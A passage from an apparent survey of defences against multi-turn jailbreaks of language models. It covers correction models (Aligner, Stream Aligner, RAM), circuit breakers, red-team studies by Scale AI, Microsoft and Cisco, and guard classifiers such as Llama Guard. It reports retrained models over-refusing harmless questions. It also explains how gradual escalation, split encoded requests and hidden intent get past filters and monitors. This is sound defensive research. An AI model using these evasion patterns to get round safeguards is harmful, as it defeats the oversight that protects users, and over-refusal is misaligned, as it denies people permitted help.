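This is ordinary supervised training, except that the input contains a draft as well as a question. It also improves the combined system of protected model and aligner. That system could arrive at $y_c$ from many different drafts, so its total probability of producing $y_c$ is at least the probability of doing so through $y_o$. If $\pi$ is the protected model and $\pi'$ the combined system, then

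$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) \;-\; \log \pi(y_o \mid x).$$

The last term depends only on the protected model, which stays the same, so training the aligner lowers an upper bound on the combined system's loss.

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had eight open models answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and the largest Llama 2 chat model 7%. The rest are probably answers that already met the team's principles, since the team left those unchanged. The team told GPT-4 and Llama 2 to change as little as possible, add no outside information and leave harmless answers alone. The final dataset had 50,000 examples.

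The aligner first learns to copy the draft answer in a warm-up stage. It then trains on real corrections and learns when to change the draft. The warm-up improved the results and worked best with between 10,000 and 50,000 copying examples.

Ji and colleagues argue that correcting answers is easier to learn than writing them. Writing an answer requires knowledge of the subject, while a corrector can take most of the content from the draft and only has to find and replace what is wrong. A small aligner might therefore be able to improve the answers of a much larger model. They also examined Aligner's internal activity and found that the early layers appeared to determine how much of the draft to change. Strengthening or weakening this signal moved the output gradually between copying and heavy rewriting. This suggests that Aligner had learned degrees of correction, but doesn't show that Aligner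 applies the right degree in response to an attack.

The aligner takes plain text as input, so it works with any protected model whose answers the operator can read, including one rented through an application programming interface (API). The resources needed to train the aligner also don't depend on the protected model's size. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), by contrast, retrains the protected model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. Ji and colleagues estimated that for a protected model with 70 billion parameters, DPO would need 11.25 times the training resources of Aligner-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

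### Gains in helpfulness and harmlessness

Ji and colleagues tested aligners with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on eleven protected models. All eleven date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now historical. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with its draft, and the score was

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{draws}}.$$

If the correction is better on 300 of 700 questions, worse on 150 and equally good on 250, the score is (300 − 150) / 700, or 21.4%. The score measures net preference for the corrected answers, so a harmlessness gain of 21.4% does not mean that 21.4% fewer answers were harmful.

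The table shows results for Aligner-7B on two sets of harmful questions, 700 each from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. The last column gives the average length of the answers before and after correction. Ji and colleagues do not specify the unit or which size of aligner produced these lengths.

| Protected model | BeaverTails, helpful (%) | BeaverTails, harmless (%) | HarmfulQA, helpful (%) | HarmfulQA, harmless (%) | Answer length |
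|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 80 → 128 |
| Claude 2 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 69.4 | 42.1 | 26 → 90 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 34.9 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 70.7 | 67 → 66 |
| Vicuna (33B) | 51.0 | 55.9 | −1.0 | 33.6 | 109 → 103 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5.2 | 2.4 | −6.6 | 4.1 | 286 → 210 |
| Mean of all eleven | 27.6 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 145 → 136 |

Alpaca, which had no safety training, gained the most in harmlessness on HarmfulQA, while Llama 2, which had extensive safety training, gained little. The mean harmlessness gain on BeaverTails rose from 19.7% with the smallest aligner to 24.5% with the largest.

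The paper gives two averages for Aligner-7B's helpfulness gain, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. The 21.9% figure is the relevant one for a safety defence because it matches the mean of the model's scores on the two sets of harmful questions. The 68.9% figure matches the mean of its scores on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries.

Aligner's changes to answer length make the harmlessness results harder to interpret. GPT-4 and Claude 2 often gave short answers or refusals, which Aligner extended with explanations and advice. It shortened Llama 2's long answers by about a quarter. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4's plain refusals scored low on harmlessness as well as on helpfulness. The judge's instructions also discouraged ties. Some of the harmlessness gain on GPT-4 may therefore have come from the judge rating explained refusals above curt ones, even if neither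 contained anything dangerous.

Human evaluators largely agreed with the automated judge. In a double-blind comparison using the smallest aligner, they put the harmlessness gain at 25.4% on GPT-4 and 62.2% on Alpaca, compared with 29.2% and 65.3% from the automated judge. In a separate check, different groups of human reviewers agreed with each other 80% to 85% of the time. But they were verifying verdicts for which GPT-4 had already supplied reasons, which probably increased their agreement.

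A simpler alternative is to have the protected model criticise and revise its own answer. On GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, compared with 17.5% and 26.9% for Aligner-7B. On Beaver, a smaller model, it made the answers more harmful. Self-critique may also be a poor choice against jailbreaks, because the model that has just complied with an attack would have to identify its own answer as harmful.

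### Adoption as a jailbreak defence

Ji and colleagues built Aligner to make ordinary answers more helpful, harmless and honest. Their tests include many plain harmful questions but no jailbreak attacks. (*SafeAligner* is a separate method with a similar name, and *SafeAligner* (2024) does cover five kinds of jailbreak. Its results say nothing about Aligner.)

Other researchers later adopted Aligner as a defence. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) list it with SmoothLLM and backtranslation among the defences that process a model's input or output. They point out that an output-side defence works only if it can make the answer harmless enough.

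There is good reason to expect aligners to give some protection against single-turn attacks. If a prompt leads the protected model to write harmful instructions, an aligner can recognise and replace them in the draft, whether the prompt was fluent or contained an odd string. Backtranslation has the same advantage, but an aligner can also change the answer and does not depend on the protected model refusing a plainer version of the request.

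### One question and one draft at a time

Aligner's input template takes one question and one answer. In a conversation, the obvious way to use it is to insert the latest message $q_t$ and the draft reply, without the earlier turns. The inputs for the office worker who wants to find her surprise party would be roughly as follows.

| Turn | Question | Draft | Best correction for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
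| 1 | Which nearby restaurants can seat forty people? | Six names | None |
| 2 | Which of those have a garden? | Three names | None |
| 3 | Which of those are closed to the public on Friday evening? | One name | None |

A perfectly trained aligner would copy all three drafts unchanged, including the one that reveals the venue. Like a filter that checks only the latest message, it cannot distinguish the office worker from someone who just wants dinner.

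The aligner could help if the protected model revealed too much in a single answer. If the third draft read, "The Orchard, because your colleagues have booked it for your party", the aligner might recognise a secret and delete the explanation. But the name would remain, so the user would still have what she wanted.

Gong and colleagues describe a type of multi-turn attack that an aligner is more likely to stop, because the final answer itself contains the harmful content. The aligner can correct that answer without knowing the earlier conversation. How well it handles multi-turn attacks therefore depends on how many end in an openly harmful answer. Published tests have since measured its success rate against such attacks.

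The software also has to store either the draft or the correction in the conversation history. If it stores the correction, the protected model's next answer builds on the safer text, which might make gradual escalation harder. If it stores the draft, the protected model continues from content the aligner was supposed to remove.

An operator could put the full conversation in the space for the question, but Aligner's template uses single question-answer pairs, and Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work. Giving the aligner only the latest question and answer causes problems even without an attack. If the question is "Which of those have a garden?", the aligner cannot tell which restaurants the user means, so it may copy the answer's list correctly but cannot check it.

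### Stream Aligner

Aligner has to wait for the complete draft and then write the answer again. With a long draft, the user may see nothing for several seconds. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, reduced this delay by correcting one sentence at a time:

1. The protected model writes the next sentence.
2. The aligner reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and copies or rewrites the sentence.
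3. The software adds the result to the answer.
4. The protected model continues from the corrected text, and the cycle repeats.

With $q$ for the question, $p$ for the answer so far, $y^1$ for the new sentence and $y^2$ for its correction, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal{A}_\theta(y^2 \mid y^1, q + p)\big].$$

In the toaster example, the aligner could replace a first sentence about finding a fork with "First unplug the toaster." The protected model would then continue from that safe advice. Since the opening of an answer influences the rest, this might also interrupt a jailbreak, but Lou and colleagues did not test the method on jailbreaks.

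In the reported results, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner improved the largest Llama 2 chat model's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, measured by the same kind of net preference score. These figures are for one of several numbers of correction rounds tested. The next table gives the scores by round, numbered from zero as in the paper.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
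|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (%) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness (%) | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

The harmlessness score was negative in six of the first seven rounds, then jumped by 48 percentage points between rounds 6 and 7. One more corrected sentence is unlikely to have such a large effect. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation methods. Choosing round 7 after seeing the results therefore makes the harmlessness gain look more certain than it is.

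The Stream Aligner paper compares these scores with 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. Both are identical to the smallest Aligner's published results on HarmfulQA, but the Stream Aligner questions came from a different source. The comparison may therefore reflect different questions as well as different methods.

With correction models of equal size, Stream Aligner took 0.8 times as long per token as Aligner and a tenth as long to show its first token. But Aligner reads the complete draft before the user sees any of it, whereas an operator who uses Stream Aligner and shows each sentence immediately cannot take it back if a later sentence makes the combination harmful.

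Stream Aligner works without access to the protected model's weights or probabilities, but the operator must be able to give the model an unfinished answer to continue. Some APIs that work with Aligner do not allow this.

### The Residual Alignment Model

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) removes the draft altogether. Its Residual Alignment Model (RAM) adds a small module that reweights the protected model's probabilities. If $P$ is the protected model and $Q$ the module, the desired distribution over whole answers is

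$$P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x).$$

To train $Q$, the developer raises the probability of good answers and lowers the probability of answers that the protected model would typically give:

$$\min_Q\; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log Q(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log Q(y \mid x)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. During generation, the protected model proposes several next tokens, and $Q$ determines how likely each one is to be chosen. Suppose the toaster answer is about to name a tool.

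| Next word | Protected model | Module | Product | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 21% |
| tongs | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 72% |
| knife | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 7% |

The most likely word changes from "fork" to "tongs". The module could not have added "tongs" if it had not been among the protected model's candidate words. SafeDecoding has a similar limitation with models whose candidates rarely include a refusal.

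This token-by-token method only approximates reweighting whole answers. The paper presents the two as exactly equivalent, but its proof treats the scaling factor at each step as independent of the earlier tokens, which is generally untrue.

RAM's designers argue that reading a draft gives Aligner an additional weakness, because it can do badly if either the question or the draft is unlike those in its training data. They tested this on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained their version of Aligner to turn rejected answers into preferred ones, then had it correct drafts from models that already gave good answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each system's answer to the data set's preferred answer, after an adjustment for length. All the protected models had been trained with DPO.

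| Protected model | Quality tested | Alone (%) | With Aligner (%) | With RAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Helpfulness | 68.0 | 55.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Harmlessness | 73.1 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | Helpfulness | 74.5 | 60.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | Harmlessness | 71.4 | 62.3 | 74.8 |

Aligner made the answers worse in all four cases, which fits the argument about unfamiliar drafts, but there are other possible reasons. The aligners had only 1 or 3 billion parameters. Also, a preferred answer in this data set is often a completely different reply rather than a small correction of the rejected one, so Aligner probably learned much less from it about keeping the good parts of a draft than it did from Ji and colleagues' data.

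The result still points to a risk for operators, because Aligner rewrites the entire answer and a small model can lose details even when the draft needs no correction. On UltraChat, a set of ordinary instructions, adding a 1-billion-parameter Aligner to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 lowered its preference rate from 8.6% to 2.8%. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, had found gains on MT-Bench. Later tests measured how much Aligner lowered scores on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions.

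RAM can use the earlier turns of a conversation because its module processes the same text as the protected model. Its preference data also included multi-turn conversations, but the labels compared the quality of final answers. The tests did not include attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages.

RAM lacks Aligner's main practical advantage. The module and the protected model must share a vocabulary, and the operator needs access to the protected model's token probabilities, which makes RAM difficult to use with closed commercial models. RAM also has a fallback: if the two models' predictions differ too much, the software ignores the module and samples from the protected model alone. The threshold is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, of 0.1. In the toaster example the divergence is about 0.75, so the software would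 go back to recommending the fork 60% of the time. The fallback protects ordinary answers from an unreliable module, but it could be dangerous in a jailbreak defence because it could disable the module when the two models differ most over a harmful answer. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding instead treats such a difference as a sign of danger.

### Attacks on the aligner itself

An aligner reads the attacker's message and a draft that the attacker has influenced, so a prompt that affects the protected model might also affect the aligner. Separate weights offer some protection, because an attack optimised for one model may not work on another, but the operator cannot rely on this.

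Small aligners are faster and cheaper, but they may be easier to defeat. Wei and colleagues' warning about less capable add-ons applies here, because a large model may handle a language, code or indirect wording that its aligner cannot. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that Stream Aligner's small models have difficulty with very unusual inputs. An attacker can produce such inputs deliberately, and an aligner that has learned to copy the draft when uncertain may copy a harmful one.

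Ji and colleagues also found that Aligner still followed additional instructions. When they asked it to emphasise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness, its corrections improved accordingly. An operator can therefore adjust its behaviour without retraining, but an attacker, who writes part of the aligner's input, may also be able to influence it. None of the published tests of Aligner, Stream Aligner or RAM described here includes an adaptive attack on the correcting model, so their harmlessness scores do not measure how it would behave if someone deliberately tried to mislead it.

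## The first tests over several turns (2024 to 2026)

In 2024 researchers began to measure how well defended models hold up when an attacker can keep talking after a refusal or build on an earlier answer. The best-known of these studies examined models that developers had retrained to resist jailbreaks. It did not cover filters or aligner models, which other teams later tested against multi-turn attacks.

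### Circuit breakers and three other retrained models

In August 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) compared human and automated attacks on four defended versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team came from Scale AI, which also tests models commercially.

One of the four defences, circuit breakers, has since become a common point of comparison. Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, developed it with colleagues in 2024. The developer retrains the model on two sets of examples, one of harmful questions with harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. On the harmful set, the training changes the model's hidden states. As Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, describe it, the quantity to minimise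 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(R,\,R_{\text{cb}})\big),$$

where $R$ is the original model's hidden state while it processes a harmful answer and $R_{\text{cb}}$ is the retrained model's state for the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a hidden state were just two numbers and the original state was (1, 0). The retrained model starts as an exact copy, so the loss starts at 1. The loss falls to 0.6 if training moves the state to (0.6, 0.8), and to zero at (0, 1). A second loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary conversations close to what they were. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its states no longer lead to a coherent harmful answer, and it may produce gibberish instead.

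Li and colleagues called the circuit-breaker version RR, for "representation rerouting". The second defence, latent adversarial training (LAT), trains the model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its hidden states. The third, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even when partway through an answer. The fourth, CYGNET, is a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking.

### Thirty minutes with a chat window

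The human attackers were experienced red-teamers, people who test models by trying to break them. They used a chat interface and could not see the model's weights or token probabilities. The 240 harmful behaviours they tried to elicit came from HarmBench.

1. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get the harmful answer.
2. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started again without seeing the first conversation.
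3. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried from the beginning, and another reviewer checked the result.
4. GPT-4o judged the jailbreaks that the reviewers had accepted, and any that it rejected did not count.

GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the accepted jailbreaks, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues therefore consider the human success rates conservative.

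For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on the three open models. For these attacks, GPT-4o judged the answers first and human reviewers checked those it flagged. The reviewers rejected 166 of the 630 flagged answers (about a quarter), often because the answer covered only part of the request or was unrelated to it. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which an attack succeeded. The combined column counts a behaviour if any of the six attacks succeeded.

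| Defence | Human attackers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0 (developers' own tests) | 0 (developers' own tests) |

With 240 behaviours, chance can move any of these figures by at most about six percentage points, far less than the gaps for RR and LAT. DERTA differs because single-turn attacks together already broke it on two thirds of the behaviours. CYGNET's automated figures come from its developers' paper and may involve a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human figure.

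The automated attacks also did not reliably show which model would hold up best against human attackers. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the automated attacks, but people broke LAT on 57 more behaviours than they broke RR on. CYGNET had the best automated results, but people broke it more often than they broke RR.

Li and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. They used 43 questions about biology with possible dangerous uses. Human red-teamers recovered the answers to 51.2%, and the six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%. The red-teamers had no training in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the team dropped it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The results suggest that some of the knowledge was still in the model,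 though they are not comparable with the HarmBench figures.

### What the Scale AI comparison leaves open

All four defences in the HarmBench tests rely on retraining, although the study's title refers to "LLM defenses" in general. Li and colleagues added no perplexity filters, guard models or other safeguards, so their results do not show how SmoothLLM, SafeDecoding or Aligner would have performed. An aligner might have corrected many of the answers counted as successful attacks, since human reviewers had found them harmful.

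CYGNET is a partial exception, because it also has a detector for harmful content. On the company's website, the detector ends the conversation when triggered, but the API used in the tests let it continue. To match the website, Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviours on which people succeeded before the detector was triggered. People succeeded on another 17 afterwards, and counting these would raise the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

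The comparison also changed several things at once. Experts replaced computer programs, and they could adapt to each answer, choose among three settings for output randomness, and send as many messages as they could in 30 minutes. Up to three people might work on the same behaviour. Some automated attacks had advantages of their own, such as GCG's access to the model's weights. The difference between 8.3% and 51.7% on RR therefore measures the combined effect of skill, effort and conversation.

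A better test of the effect of the number of turns would have given the same red-teamers the same amount of time but made them start a new conversation for every message. Li and colleagues mention restricting people to a single turn as an idea for future work. They found that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. This shows how people preferred to work given the choice, but some of them might also have succeeded with a single, carefully written message.

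The study did not measure over-refusal, but the red-teamers' comments suggest that it was a problem. One said that RR could start producing gibberish when asked a general question about what doctors do, because the answer would eventually mention disease. Another had found harmless topics that CYGNET would not discuss, and a third said they would not want to use any of the models. These are a few optional remarks from people hired to attack the models, but they raise the possibility that RR did best against human attackers partly because it broke off so many conversations, harmful or not.

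### The same text in one message or in several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, kept the content of the attack fixed and changed only its format. They encoded harmful requests and sent each one either as a single message or in pieces over several messages. The attacker did not adapt to the model's replies, so the multi-turn version had no advantage from persuasion or better planning.

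They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now superseded, and labelled the answers by hand. The single-turn version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%. Among cases where the model had understood the request, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. Splitting up the text raised the success rate a little on average, but this increase was far smaller than the gap between human and automated attackers in the Scale AI study.

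Results differed between models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only in one message. GPT-3.5 often failed to understand the encoded requests, especially when they arrived in pieces, which may have protected it.

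Gibbs and colleagues add the two one-sided shares together and call the result "prompting structure asymmetry". For Claude 3 Opus it is 50%. However, they ran each prompt only once in each format, and answers vary from run to run. If every attack had a 50% chance of success in either format, the format would make no difference. Yet out of 100 attacks, about 75 would work in at least one format and 50 of those in only one, giving an asymmetry of 67%.

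The direction of the difference is better evidence than its size, but the number of successful attacks may be very small. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus are consistent with as few as 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only over several turns and one worked only in a single message. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small but think chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern across models.

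### Filters and the length of a conversation

The same team tested NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit, and a simpler judge of their own. Both filters use a language model to decide whether a prompt is harmful. Each ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and read either each message separately or the whole conversation. The next table gives the results in percent. "Missed" means the filter let the attack through. The last two columns give false alarms on harmless encoded conversations, first on neutral subjects and then on subjects with alarming words, such as preventing domestic abuse.

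| Filter | Multi-turn missed, separate messages | Multi-turn missed, whole conversation | Single-turn missed | False alarms, neutral | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 50.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 51.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 27.2 | 6.4 | 77.1 |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 35.7 |

With GPT-4, both filters blocked every multi-turn attack but missed some of the same attacks in a single message. This may be partly because Gibbs and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any message in the conversation. A longer conversation therefore gave the filter more chances to flag something, rightly or wrongly, as extra deletions do in Erase-and-Check. NeMo with GPT-4 also flagged over 95% of the harmless conversations. The judge with GPT-4 was much more selective on neutral subjects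 but still blocked more than a third of the harmless conversations that contained alarming words.

Giving the GPT-3.5 filters the whole conversation made them miss more attacks. An alarming phrase may stand out less in a long text, much as an odd string has less effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the filters often reacted to harmful-sounding words without identifying what the user was asking for. A filter therefore has to be able to interpret the conversation history as well as have access to it.

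### Inside a circuit-breaker model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested RR, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, with an automated multi-turn attack that escalates gradually. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the answers. The attacker had at most ten turns and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation up to ten times.

Across ten harmful goals, the attack succeeded 54.2% of the time on RR and 64.2% on the original Llama 3. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks absent from their circuit breakers' training. The 3.8% and 54.2% figures are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different goals and judges, and the multi-turn attacker had more opportunities.

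The comparison between the two models is cleaner because both faced the same attack. Circuit breakers lowered its success rate by only ten percentage points. The team planned 20 runs per goal for each model, but many of the reported percentages are impossible with 20 runs, so some runs must be missing from the count. Even with all 200 runs per model, a ten-point difference would be only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Results also varied widely between goals, from 7.1% to 94.4% on RR.

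Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge did not always agree with their definition of success. For a closer look, they carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's hidden states. They first trained a small classifier to distinguish hidden states for harmful answers from those for harmless ones, using thousands of single-turn examples from the circuit breakers' training data. It was over 99% accurate on held-out data of the same kind. They then took the last, harmful answer from each conversation and had the model process the same words after different amounts of the earlier conversation.

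When the model processed only the final question and answer, the classifier generally labelled a large share of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier turn usually reduced this share sharply, even though the answer's wording stayed the same in every test. With the full conversation, the classifier labelled most of the tokens as harmless. The share labelled as harmful rose again when the team replaced the conversation with a plain request for the same content.

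This may explain why circuit breakers had so little effect. Their training redirects hidden states that resemble those for harmful single-turn answers. In these conversations, the harmful answer produced states closer to those for the ordinary examples, which the training was designed to leave unchanged.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests to see which parts of the conversation mattered. Putting the entire history into one user message hardly changed the results, so the model did not seem to treat its own earlier answers differently from the same text supplied by a user. Hiding those answers from the model made its final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

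The evidence comes from five conversations, one kind of attack and a small model from 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier, which was trained only on single-turn examples, may have responded to some other difference between short exchanges and long conversations instead of a difference in harmfulness. Either way, a detector trained on the hidden states of single-turn examples may fail when the same answer comes at the end of a conversation, which is a reason for caution about methods such as TrajGuard.

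### Hidden intent, context or more attempts

Multi-turn attacks may succeed for at least three reasons. The attacker can hide their intent by spreading it over messages that look harmless. The accumulated context can make a model more willing to give an answer it would otherwise refuse. Or a conversation may simply give the attacker more attempts.

The office worker's questions about restaurants get past a filter that reads only the latest message because their intent is hidden. Hidden intent is less convincing as the main explanation for the Scale AI results, because a retrained model processes the whole conversation. The red-teamers also sorted their successful attacks into seven types, and only one consists of messages that seem harmless individually. That type worked on all four defences, but so did openly harmful requests.

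Bullwinkel and colleagues' results support the second explanation. Their classifier rated the same answer as less harmful after a longer conversation, even though all the text was available to the model. However, their single-message test suggests that the model responds to the accumulated text and not to the number of turns. A conversation may mainly be a convenient way for the attacker to get the model to write some of that text.

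The third explanation is that several turns give an attacker several attempts, which would raise the success rate even if models had no special weakness in long conversations. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Sending one message in each of ten new conversations would then work as well as sending ten messages in the same conversation.

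Real attempts are rarely independent. If attacks always succeed on one tenth of the behaviours and never on the rest, the success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after ten. The Scale AI figures fall between this case and full independence. If the six automated attacks had succeeded independently, together they would have broken RR on about 12% of the behaviours and DERTA on about 86%. The actual figures were 8.3% and 68.3%. Extra attempts helped, but the attacks tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

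More attempts of the same kind would therefore probably not have raised the automated result on RR from 8.3% to 51.7%. Even if every repeat were independent, reaching 51.7% would take nine runs of all six attacks. But people can learn from a refusal and try something different, so their later attempts may be better than their first. The study does not show how much of their success came from this learning and how much from the earlier messages in the conversation.

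Two papers from 2026 put more emphasis on the attacker's search for messages that work. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that several multi-turn attacks did much worse when they had fewer interactions with the model, so a reported success rate partly depends on how much the attacker was allowed to search. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that about half of an attack's messages were enough on average to get equally far in a new conversation, although the attacker may have needed the other messages to find that half. Long conversations may therefore help attackers partly by letting them find a shorter one that works.

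The explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies between attacks, but they point to different defences. A defence against hidden intent needs to read the earlier messages. If accumulated context is the problem, reading more of the conversation could mislead the defence as well as the protected model, so it may help to check the answer separately. Limits on repeated attempts would address the third problem, and Li and colleagues suggest that future defences could explore them. An attacker might avoid these limits by opening a new account after every refusal.

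### The gap in newer closed models

The models in these early studies are now old. In May 2026, the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It reports results for 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need additional protection.

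Most of the gaps Conley and Chang highlight are increases in success rate from single-turn to multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, at 2.2%, but 11.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4 went from 2.7% to 24.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4%. Cisco's summary gives ranges across the Claude models of 2.2% to 3.6% for single-turn attacks and 11.2% to 16.2% for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's increase as ninefold, while Gemini's was about fourfold. But Gemini's increase was more than twice as large in percentage points, so GPT-5.4's higher ratio partly reflects its low starting rate.

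All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The attack success rate against Nova Lite was 34.7 percentage points lower over several turns, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, at 7.9%. For eight of the models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points. Models from 2025 and 2026 therefore still show a gap between the two kinds of test, but multi-turn attacks are not always more successful.

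An earlier Cisco study of eight open models had found a more uniform pattern. Multi-turn attacks in that study succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, and over 90% of the time on Mistral Large-2, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

One of the largest differences in the 2026 test came from switching reasoning on or off. Without reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 88.3% of multi-turn attacks, the highest rate in the test. With reasoning, the rate was 44.8 percentage points lower, or about 43.5%. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time or money could unintentionally make the model easier to jailbreak. The comparison covers only one model, so it does not establish that reasoning helps in general.

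Conley and Chang used different sets of attacks for the single-turn and multi-turn measurements, whereas Gibbs and colleagues sent the same text in both formats. The gap between a model's two results may therefore depend partly on which harmful goals and techniques were in each set. The multi-turn attacker could also adapt to the model's answers, so this test, like some earlier ones, combines the effect of conversation with that of extra attempts.

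The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model and nearly five attacks per conversation. Attacks within the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks. This matters little for Gemini's 55-point gap but could matter for the ranking of models with similar scores.

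Conley and Chang tested the models through their APIs, without the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards that an operator might add. Chang told Help Net Security that such safeguards reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. That is plausible but needs separate evidence, because their test could not measure how many of the successful attacks those safeguards would have stopped.

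## Trained classifiers on prompts and answers (2023 to 2026)

The content filters that Cisco left out of its tests are often guard classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. They can therefore flag a fluent attack that a perplexity filter would let through. How much they catch depends largely on their training examples and on how much of the exchange they receive.

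### Llama Guard

To build a guard classifier, a developer lists harms and describes what is and isn't acceptable under each one. People or language models label example texts according to the list, and the developer trains a model on the labelled texts. The model scores each new text, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

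In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta applied this method to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Llama Guard receives the list of harms, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories that the text violates. The score is the probability that the first word is "unsafe".

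Judging the user and the assistant separately matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, an answer that falls under criminal planning.

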